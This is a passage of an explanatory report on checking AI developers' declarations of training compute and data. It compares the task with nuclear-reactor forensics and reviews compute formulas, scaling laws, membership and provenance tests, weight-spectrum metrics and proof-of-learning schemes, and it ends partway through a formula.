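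They chose JEEP II, a small civilian research reactor in Norway that operated from 1966 to 2018. Its operators started it up and shut it down several times on a typical day and noted every change by hand in logbooks, all of which survive. Pen recorders also drew sensor readings on paper rolls, about 700 metres of them in a typical year. Digital recorders gradually replaced the paper ones from the early 2000s. Only about 75 rolls remain, from 2008 to 2013, on a shelf labelled with instructions to discard them after five years.

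The team compared two independent sets of readings from one week in early 2010. A paper roll recorded the temperature difference between the water entering and leaving the core, which rises with the reactor's power. Every 20 seconds, a digital file recorded the current in radiation detectors around the reactor tank, which also rises with power. The two records matched on when the reactor was running. On 6 February it shut down six times. Over the week it produced 66.9 percent of the energy it would have produced at constant full power, equivalent to 4.68 days at full power.

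This is far more detail than any isotope ratio could provide. The agreement between the sensors is also good evidence that the records are genuine, because the sensors measured different physical quantities and stored them in different ways. Reistad and colleagues conclude that records can yield meaningful information that would be difficult to fake. They tested this on one week at a well-documented civilian reactor, and would have struggled to interpret some entries without help from an experienced member of staff. Military reactors may have less complete archives, and the people who understand them are retiring.

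The team published the digital file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents, so that later changes could be detected. Changing even one reading would produce a different hash. Anyone can therefore check that the file is still the one the team copied in July 2021, but the hash can't show what happened to the file before then.

For older paper records, forensic examiners can analyse the ink, look for alterations under different kinds of light, and detect the faint impressions that writing leaves on the sheets below. These impressions can show the order in which someone filled in the pages of a logbook. Dating the paper itself is difficult over a few decades. Reistad and colleagues expect that investigators would stop relying on the documents and return to physical samples if reasonable doubts about authenticity remained. In Norway they would have plenty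 of fuel to sample, because all the fuel JEEP II used in 52 years is stored at the site.

A project in Germany aims to combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers have gained access to the archives of a former civilian research programme in Karlsruhe, which included a pilot reprocessing plant and two heavy-water reactors that ran between 1961 and 1984. Other countries have used heavy-water reactors to make plutonium for weapons, so the archives are realistic practice material. The researchers propose to check whether the documents agree with one another, and then whether they agree with forensic measurements, for example on samples from inside a reactor core. They still have to work out how to search such a large archive, how to handle gaps in it, and how to combine written records with measurements when both are uncertain.

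## Why final weights do not determine the compute that produced them

Anyone who reconstructs a reactor's history from fuel or waste can rely on half-lives and fission yields, which do not depend on who runs the reactor. Researchers have no such constants for trained models, only a simple formula for training compute and a family of empirical formulas for the loss. Both depend on how much text the developer used in training, and the weights do not record that amount.

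### The six-times formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. Each weight contributes one multiplication and one addition to the prediction, and calculating the gradient takes about twice as much work as the prediction. That makes six operations per weight and token, so *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the standard approximation as

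*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* the number of tokens processed in training.

The formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly a part that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6 percent less. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports figures 12 to 20 percent above the formula for three older Meta models, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the multiplier between 5 and 8 in most cases. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights on each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) finds that the formula remains accurate for them if *N* counts only the weights in use.

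An inspector who has the model can count *N*. The trouble lies with *D*, as two of Meta's older models illustrate. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that they trained a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. For Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, Meta gives a figure of over 15 trillion. The estimates are

Llama 2 70B: 6 · (70 × 10⁹) · (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

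Llama 3 70B: 6 · (70 × 10⁹) · (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Llama 3 70B took about 7.5 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B, but both models have 80 layers of the same width, and each file takes up roughly 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The Llama 3 file is slightly larger because Meta increased the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, a design choice unrelated to the length of training.

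File size can mislead in the other direction too. Meta trained a much smaller Llama 3 model on the same amount of text, with about as much compute as Llama 2 70B:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

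Meta's reported chip-hours make the largest of these estimates plausible. Spread over 6.4 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 27 percent of the chip's theoretical peak. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives 20 to 60 percent as the usual range. But the chip-hours and the token count are both records of the training process. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the newer family, gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, while Touvron and colleagues give 2 trillion, and one would have to ask Meta which is right.

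Neither 70-billion-weight model reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a dense model of that size would cross it after about 24 trillion tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes a small model whose developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The training compute behind a file of 70 billion weights could therefore be above or below the threshold.

### Scaling laws as a substitute for yields

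The closest thing to a known yield is a scaling law, a formula that links a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the most popular version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with a set of models called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *L* is the loss on text the model has not seen. *E* is the part of the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers find the five constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* by training a series of smaller models and fitting the curve to their losses.

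Developers use such laws to plan training. Meta trained models with budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and used a related formula to calculate that the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have 402 billion weights and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens.

The law's constants describe one developer's recipe, so an inspector who counts *N*, measures *L* and solves for *D* may get the wrong answer for another developer's model. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, the results depend heavily on the source of the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. The units also vary between models. Llama 3's vocabulary averages 3.94 characters of English per token, against 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same text contains about 20 percent fewer tokens, and the two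 models' losses per token are not directly comparable.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, are more optimistic about finding constants. They argue that all current language models share the same exponents, with *α* and *β* both close to one third, and show that this fits three published model families. They call this a hypothesis that needs further testing. Even if they are right, the coefficients *A* and *B* still depend on the data and the architecture, and *B* also depends on the learning rate and on how much text the developer processes in each training step.

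With an exponent of one third, it takes eight times as much data to halve the data term. An inspector who runs the formula backwards and overestimates the term by a factor of two will therefore underestimate the data by a factor of eight. A recipe with a 20 percent lower coefficient *B* reaches the same loss with about half the data, because 0.8³ is 0.512. An inspector therefore cannot tell a better recipe from a longer run by the loss alone, much as a single isotope ratio can fit several reactor histories.

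Researchers also disagree about the constants for a single recipe. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the law to 240 data points from the Chinchilla models and obtained 0.366 for *β*, compared with the 0.285 published by Hoffmann and colleagues. Halving the data term takes about 11 times as much data with the published value and less than 7 times as much with the refitted one. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined another of Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, which governs how to divide a compute budget between weights and data. It confirmed the central estimate but found a margin of uncertainty more than forty times as wide as the published one. The formula itself is also unsettled, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that gives smaller errors in most tests on another set of models.

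Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much this matters for compute. They took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that fitted the data at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread came from imperfect fitting, since the standard curves missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 percent. Better fitting would not remove all of it. In an example with artificial data, two curves within 1 percent of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

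The ambiguity should be smaller for a model close in scale to the reference runs, but the largest models are rarely that close. Meta's flagship model used nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest run in its scaling study. Only the developer is likely to have reference runs that share the model's recipe, so an inspector who needs those runs is again dependent on process records.

The number of weights puts no obvious ceiling on the amount of training. An inspector who wanted to estimate training without using the loss could assume that developers divide their compute efficiently between weights and data, for which a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, this gives 1.4 trillion tokens, which is not far off for Llama 2 but less than a tenth of the true figure for Llama 3. Meta (2024) explains that it trained its 8-billion-weight model well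 past the efficient amount, about 200 billion tokens, because performance was still improving at 15 trillion and a small model is cheaper to run. Touvron and colleagues likewise saw no sign that the loss of the Llama 2 models had stopped falling at 2 trillion tokens.

### Compute that leaves no proportionate trace

The six-times formula covers only the operations that process training text and update the weights. Developers also use compute for work that affects the weights indirectly or not at all.

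In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for three steps: generating the answers, running them through a reference model, and updating the weights. The first two steps each take about two operations per weight per token, and the update takes six. If the developer trains on every token the model generates, 40% of the compute goes to the first two steps, which don't change the weights.

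Generating training data can take far more compute than updating the weights. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the search took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on the resulting move took 10¹¹. A count based on the training updates would capture about 0.2 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its trend line partly for this reason.

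Synthetic data, text generated by one model to train another, raises a similar problem. The new model's weights reflect what the text contains, but a page has the same effect on them whether a large model took a long time to generate it or a person wrote it. It is also hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text. Models also help select data. For Llama 3, Meta used Llama 2 to classify web documents by quality, then used the results to train the filters that selected which pages to keep. That computation affected the final weights only through the choice of pages.

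In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger teacher. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* and *AdditiveLLM* (2025), Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B, with 1.23 billion weights, partly on the next-token predictions of two teachers with 8 and 70 billion weights. The small model processed up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP by the six-times formula. If both teachers processed all of that text, at two operations per weight per token, they used about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 21 times as much. Training the teachers took still more compute.

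Failed and exploratory runs leave the least trace in the final weights. Meta's scaling study, for example, involved models of up to 16 billion weights, none of which became part of the flagship model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and estimates the compute used to develop each one. For the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A finished model may benefit from such an innovation, but its weights don't show how many experiments it took to find it.

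How much of this matters to a regulator depends on what a declaration has to include. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting the compute used for the teacher's predictions in distillation and for AlphaGo Zero's games, because the games depended on the state of the model in training. It recommends leaving out discarded runs and reusable synthetic data, but acknowledges that leaving out synthetic data conflicts with the EU AI Act, whose recitals list generating it among the activities that count. Under either definition, an inspector would need sources other than the weights to learn about most of this compute.

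### Many histories for one model, and many models from one recipe

A model's final weights do not determine the total compute used to develop it. If the developer had done one more exploratory run and discarded the result, total compute would be higher but the weights would be identical.

Counting only the final run reduces the problem but does not remove it. Large runs crash often, and Meta attributes 148 interruptions of Llama 3 405B training to faulty chips alone. After a crash, the developer has to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. The lost steps used compute but left nothing in the model. The loss was small for Llama 3, since Meta reports that its runs spent more than 95 percent of the time on effective training.

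The update rule also discards information. A weight's final value is its starting value plus the sum of all its changes, and many different sequences of changes have the same sum. A weight that went from 0.50 to 0.47 could have moved there in one step, in three equal steps, or over thousands of steps back and forth. Two quite different runs are extremely unlikely to bring all 70 billion weights to exactly the same values. But nobody can list the histories that might have led to a given set of weights, so an inspector has to work with summaries such as the loss, which many different runs can share.

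Repeating the declared run doesn't settle the matter, because training the same model several times can give different weights even with identical code and data (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the result is 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. In training, thousands of chips add up gradients in an order that can vary from run to run, and each step starts from the slightly different weights that the previous one produced. Meta added up gradients at higher precision for Llama 3. Weights can also differ because of silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, and Meta recorded six interruptions from it.

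Fission is random too, but a gram of uranium contains more than 10²¹ atoms, so the random events average out and equal irradiation gives nearly equal isotope ratios. The randomness in training does not average out this way in individual weights, so if an inspector repeated a run and got different weights, this would not show that the declaration was false. The inspector would need to know how large a difference to expect from an honest repetition. Repeating the run for Llama 3 70B would also take another 6.4 million chip-hours.

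Aguirre and Millet conclude that a trusted system has to record and certify each step as it happens. Millet's company sells secure hardware, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but other researchers also look for evidence outside the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that use chips, external devices and people, and none relies on final weights alone.

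### What the weights could still rule out

Weights contain far more information than a handful of isotope ratios. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up more than a trillion bits, and the training data helped shape them. An inspector can test a declaration without recovering the whole history, by showing that the declared history could not plausibly have produced the model.

A model's performance offers some evidence of how much compute was used to train it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 2 70B scored 69.7 percent before fine-tuning and Llama 3 70B scored 79.5, so the two are easy to tell apart by performance despite their similar size. Llama 3 8B, which took about as much compute as Llama 2 70B, scored 66.6. In these three cases the score follows compute more closely than size. But three models are a very small sample, and Llama 3 8B was 9 points behind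 Llama 2 70B on a test of general knowledge. Meta attributes the improvement in Llama 3 to better and more varied data as well as larger scale, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

*Training Compute Thresholds* suggests using the link between compute and performance to find outliers. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation. This seems sensible because it doesn't require an exact estimate. But good data, a strong teacher model or a more efficient method could also explain the result, and methods improve every year, so the result wouldn't prove that the declaration was false. A mediocre score is even less informative, because a developer can use a lot of compute inefficiently.

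The strongest evidence that compute leaves a measurable mark on a model comes from Meta's forecast of its flagship model's score on a science test. Meta based the forecast on small runs on its own data and results from the Llama 2 models. The forecast spanned more than three orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low. A verifier with access to the same runs could compare a finished model's score with the score expected from its declared compute, which would be similar to checking a fuel assembly against others with trusted histories.

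Declarations about data may be easier to contradict than declarations about compute. Meta states that the training data for Llama 3 8B ends in March 2023. If a model reliably gave details of events after its declared cutoff, the declaration would be wrong or incomplete, however many tokens the model was trained on. Experiments on finished models have looked for more specific traces of training data.

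## Experiments on what a finished model reveals about its training

A tester who has only the finished model can examine its weights, or send it text and record the output. Researchers have used both methods to investigate which data the developer used and in what order, whether the model descends from another, and how well or how long the developer trained it. They mostly study models with a public history or train their own, so that they can check their answers, as the team at Clab checked its answers against the operator's records.

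### Single texts

A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text from its training data. Membership inference uses this tendency to test whether a given text was in the data. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. A standard copyright notice gets a high probability whether or not the developer trained on that particular copy.

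Researchers often grade these tests by the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The outside texts have to be similar to the training texts in date and topic, because otherwise a test can score well by detecting those differences rather than whether a text was in the training data.

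*CheckMIABench* (2026) makes the comparison fair by using Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and data order are public. The developers trained these models for 143,000 steps, or about one and a half passes through the data. The benchmark takes each model from step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass, and compares texts from before that step with texts from after it. None of the tests did significantly better than guessing on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, one test found 2.5 times as many training texts as guessing would on the smallest model, but this advantage shrank on the larger ones.

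A more compute-intensive approach is to train many reference models on known data to learn how a text's probability changes when training includes it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tried this on models trained for one pass over an efficient amount of data for their size. The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size, though it could be higher under less typical training conditions, such as more than one pass over the data.

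Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a smaller dataset, leaves clearer traces. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. The tester needs a reference model as well as the fine-tuned one. On one dataset, the test identified 19.8 percent of the training texts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At those rates, if the tester checked 500 texts that the developer had used and 500 that it had not, the test would correctly flag about 99 and falsely flag about 5.

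Even a perfect membership test would show only that the developer trained the model on a text. It would not show how many times the developer used that text or how much other text went into the model, so it would not measure compute.

### Datasets and mixtures

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. It applies several membership tests to a whole dataset and checks whether the model treats that dataset differently from comparable text that the developer could not have used. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that existing tests on single texts did no better than random guessing, but that the combined test worked with few false positives. The method requires a private comparison set with the same statistical properties as the suspected data.

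Such a set is hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) fine-tuned a model on blog posts by a single author and held out a random selection of the author's other posts for comparison. The two groups still differed measurably, and even slight differences can produce false positives. The paper proposes generating artificial comparison text instead. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only reference models that were certainly not trained on the dataset and the ability to query the model being tested.

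All of these methods require the suspected dataset, so they could help show that a declaration omits a particular book collection, but they could not list everything it omits. The IAEA has the same difficulty with undeclared facilities.

*WARP* (2026) has the broader aim of estimating from the weights what share of the training data came from each of several domains. Its estimates of a domain's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, both older and much smaller than current language models. The method has to be calibrated on a reference checkpoint, but its accuracy held up when that checkpoint came from a different stage of training. Like the isotope ratios in North Korea, the estimates give proportions and not amounts, and a model trained on one trillion tokens can have the same data mixture as one trained on ten trillion.

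### The order of the data

The order of the training data leaves a faint trace because later examples tend to affect the finished model more strongly than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use it to test whether a model derives from a particular training run. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the earlier writing survive.) The tester needs a sample of the training examples with their positions in the run, and the probabilities that the suspect model gives them. The test statistic is

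*r* = rank correlation of [log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)] with *t*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability the suspect model gives to example *x*, *p*₀(*x*) is the probability from an unrelated reference model, and *t* is the position of *x* in the run. Subtracting the reference model's value corrects for texts that are easy to predict anyway. It cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten.

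Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so the probabilities from an unrelated model can correlate with the order only by chance. This gives the test an exact *p*-value, the probability of a correlation at least as strong if the model had nothing to do with the run. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 would be undetectable in a hundred examples, but in a million it is about ten standard errors from zero.

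Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and from OLMo, another open family, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The *p*-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six models. Four of the six were Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, the smallest Pythia size in the test. The test could still detect the order of the first pass in one OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training, and in a second model after another 2.3 trillion, but it needed more queries in both cases.

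According to its developer's documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the team found that it matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a *p*-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This closely resembles an inspector's check on spent fuel, but the mismatch concerns which data the developer used and does not measure compute. The team could also run the test only because a process record, the order of the training data, was public.

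Commercial developers might refuse to publish that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they could disclose part of it, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The team also tried to identify a model from its generated text, without access to the model. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needed only a few hundred, but the tester had to repeat the last part of the training run.

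Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested whether a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, reveal the order in which it was trained on different facts. They gave 16,000 famous people made-up names, so that the model could not rely on its earlier training, and divided them into groups. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about six groups, one after another, then recorded its activations for questions about each name. A simple classifier trained on the activations for some of the names could distinguish the first group from the last with over 90 percent accuracy on the remaining names, where guessing would give 50 percent. Groups from neighbouring stages were harder to separate.

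The team then trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together. Accuracy fell to about 63 percent, still above chance. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights and in a Llama model with 8 billion, where accuracy was about 85 percent. For individual training questions, the signal was much weaker, at about 60 percent accuracy, and it disappeared after the mixed training.

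This is one of the few experiments in which the amount of training affected the trace. The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order the model was trained on them. When the team trained on one group for 15 passes instead of 5, that group moved further towards the recent end, and the team expects a large enough difference would put groups in the wrong order. A group's position therefore depends on both how recently and how heavily the model was trained on it, and one number cannot separate the two, just as a single cesium ratio cannot separate burnup from cooling time. The tester also needs examples from known stages to train the classifier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so it is not known whether the same trace forms when a developer trains a model from scratch.

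### Ancestry

Developers often start from an existing model instead of random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this that compares the weights of two models and needs no training data. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their numbering is arbitrary. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models share an ancestor, units with the same number tend to pair up. If each model began from its own random weights, the pairs are random too, which again allows an exact *p*-value.

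The team applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama models. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them, with *p*-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

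To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, using four versions of the test. The lowest of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, which is unsurprising among that many results.

The exact *p*-values are valid only if both models have the same architecture and at least one of them underwent ordinary training. A more robust version of the test drops these requirements. It separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones, but only experiments, not a proof, support its reliability. It can also compare individual layers, and the team used it to work out which layers Meta had probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

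Ancestry bears indirectly on compute because a descendant inherits the results of its ancestor's training. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so Llemma's 750 billion are about 27 percent of the combined total. If a developer declared only the later training, a test that revealed the ancestor would show that the declared compute was incomplete. The regulator would still have to get the missing figure from the developer of the ancestor.

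The method also cannot tell whether one of two models descends from the other or both descend from a third. It treats a model as independent if its developer started from new random weights, even if the developer then trained it to imitate another model. It would therefore miss the compute that went into that other model.

If the weights are secret, a tester can still compare a suspect model's output with that of each candidate parent, meaning a model it may have been derived from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short random prompts to both models and count how often the two predict the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester needs control models known not to be ancestors of the suspect. A candidate is identified as the parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often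 than with every other candidate and control.

The team used more than 600 models from the website Hugging Face. One benchmark contained general-purpose models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the other a more varied set with fewer than 1 billion. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that were right, and recall is the share of true descendants that it found:

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
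|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts found more descendants but also slightly increased the share of wrong results, because the test began to pick up resemblances unrelated to ancestry. The control models mattered more, and with only four chosen at random, precision fell to 55 percent on the first benchmark and below 10 percent on the second. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that extensive modification can weaken a model's resemblance to its parent, and they did not test models with more than 4 billion weights.

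### Weight matrices and model quality

The tests above all require something to compare the model with, such as a dataset, a training order or another model. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a measure that requires only the weights. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, and a matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*, where *W* is the matrix, are the squares of these amounts. In trained models, large eigenvalues tend to become rarer roughly according to a power law,

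*ρ*(*λ*) ∝ *λ*^(−*α*),

where *ρ*(*λ*) is the density of eigenvalues near *λ*. With an *α* of 3, doubling *λ* makes eigenvalues 8 times rarer, and with an *α* of 5, 32 times rarer. According to the theory, most layers of a well-trained model have an *α* between 2 and 6. A higher value indicates too little training, and a lower one indicates that the model has memorised its training data too closely. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) used such measures to compare published models without any training or test data.

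Two papers from late 2026 disagree about how much these measures reveal. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, a team that includes Mahoney, offer a statistical explanation and a new measure based on the last layer:

*F* = constant + ½ · ln(*A*/*G*),

where *A* is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and *G* their geometric mean. Eigenvalues of 2 and 2 give a ratio of 1, while 1 and 4 give 2.5/2, or 1.25. Lower values of *F* went with higher accuracy. The correlation was −0.71 across a large number of image models, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion weights. Six models are too few for correlations of this size to be strong evidence. The measure did not work for vision transformers, a common type of image model, or for models that used a training technique called dropout before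 the last layer.

The match was much closer within a single training run. As two Pythia models trained, a version of the measure correlated with their loss on test text at 0.986 and 0.965. Loss usually falls as training continues, so in such a run the measure also tracks the length of training. But the team set the measure's scale using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, and someone with only the final weights would not know which checkpoint that was.

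Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argue that measures of this kind have no causal connection with quality. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and every layer had an average *α* between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. They then altered individual layers. Some altered networks kept almost all their accuracy even though *α* moved far outside the recommended range, while others did no better than guessing with *α* still around 5. In similar experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, the correlation between *α* and performance was close to zero, at −0.04 and −0.13.

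The team also trained networks while holding *α* between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. They attribute the usual range partly to the random values developers normally start from and partly to the training algorithm. Of 10,000 untrained layers, a few had an *α* between 2 and 6 by chance.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wilson and colleagues show that a measure can follow quality when models have a similar background, while Mason-Williams and colleagues show that *α* does not determine quality. The second finding matters more for checking a declaration, because a verifier often cannot assume that two developers used similar methods.

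Other experiments support this caution. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) used *α* to predict what share of a network's training examples had wrong labels. The predictions explained 98.4 percent of the variation when only that share changed, but failed when the training settings changed too. Martin and Mahoney described a related problem, Simpson's paradox, in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021). When models differ in several ways, a pattern that holds within each group can disappear or reverse in the combined data.

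### The amount of training

A literature search found no study that recovers a language model's training compute from its weights alone. The nearest result is *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), which estimates the number of images used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores all changes in a small additional set of weights. The overall size of these changes was closely related to the number of images. On more than 2,000 fine-tuned models, the mean error was 0.36 images.

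The accuracy is impressive, but the task is much easier than estimating the compute used to train a language model. LoRA separates the effect of fine-tuning from everything that came before, so the tester in effect knows the starting point, just as Jaffke and colleagues had to know the initial enrichment of their fuel. A language model trained from scratch starts from random weights, which the finished model no longer contains. The number of images also doesn't determine the amount of compute, because someone can train on the same few images for a short or a long time.

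Other methods learn from examples how a network's weights relate to its training. Researchers train a large population of networks, called a model zoo, and record the settings, weights and performance of each. They then train another model to predict the settings and performance from the weights. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) predicted test accuracy and training settings in this way. According to *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), the approach can also predict how many passes through the training data (epochs) a network has completed.

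The number of passes through the data directly measures how long a network was trained, so under these conditions the weights contain a readable trace of training length. But the researchers could learn from a population of networks with known histories. An equivalent population for Llama 3 70B would require many training runs of that size.

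## Tests that use checkpoints and training records

A verifier who has only the finished weights must infer the training history from them. If the developer also hands over a training transcript, the verifier can start from a declared history and check whether it leads to those weights. Inspectors' software for spent fuel similarly uses the operator's declaration to calculate what the Fork detector should register. A training transcript contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The developer writes the transcript, so the verifier needs a way to check that it is true.

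### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the first formal check of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They intended it mainly for ownership disputes, in which a company has to show that it trained a model someone else also claims. During training, the company saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used at each step and a hash of those examples.

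The verifier begins with the first checkpoint, which should contain random numbers from the declared distribution. A statistical test can distinguish such numbers from trained weights after about seven training steps in one of the two networks the team tried, and after a single step in the other. If the company started from an existing model instead, it must also supply a proof for that model, and so on back to a random start. This chain would show how much training the ancestor received, which the ancestry tests could not.

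Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training for the segments with the largest changes in each pass through the data. A segment passes if the verifier's result is close enough to the saved checkpoint. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because they expected errors in a false record to be easiest to detect there.

The researchers repeated segments of training instead of the whole run because restarting from a saved checkpoint leaves rounding differences less time to build up. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on 50,000 images for 200 passes, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. They measured the discrepancy between the original and repeated models as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. It was about 0.001 after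 a single step but 0.955 after the whole run, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Software settings that make calculations more repeatable reduced this only to 0.569. With one checkpoint per pass, which many developers save anyway, the discrepancy stayed well below that of a full repetition.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to fool the original scheme. The scheme also addresses a different threat from the one that concerns a regulator. In an ownership dispute, the impostor never trained the model and wants to imitate the record with little computing. A developer who misreports a training run has the true record to work from, and may be willing to use more computing than the run itself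 took.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter standard for this second situation. The developer, or prover, has trained a model on a dataset and wants to convince the verifier of this. A valid proof of training data must satisfy

Pr(verifier accepts an honest transcript) ≥ 1 − *δ*₁,

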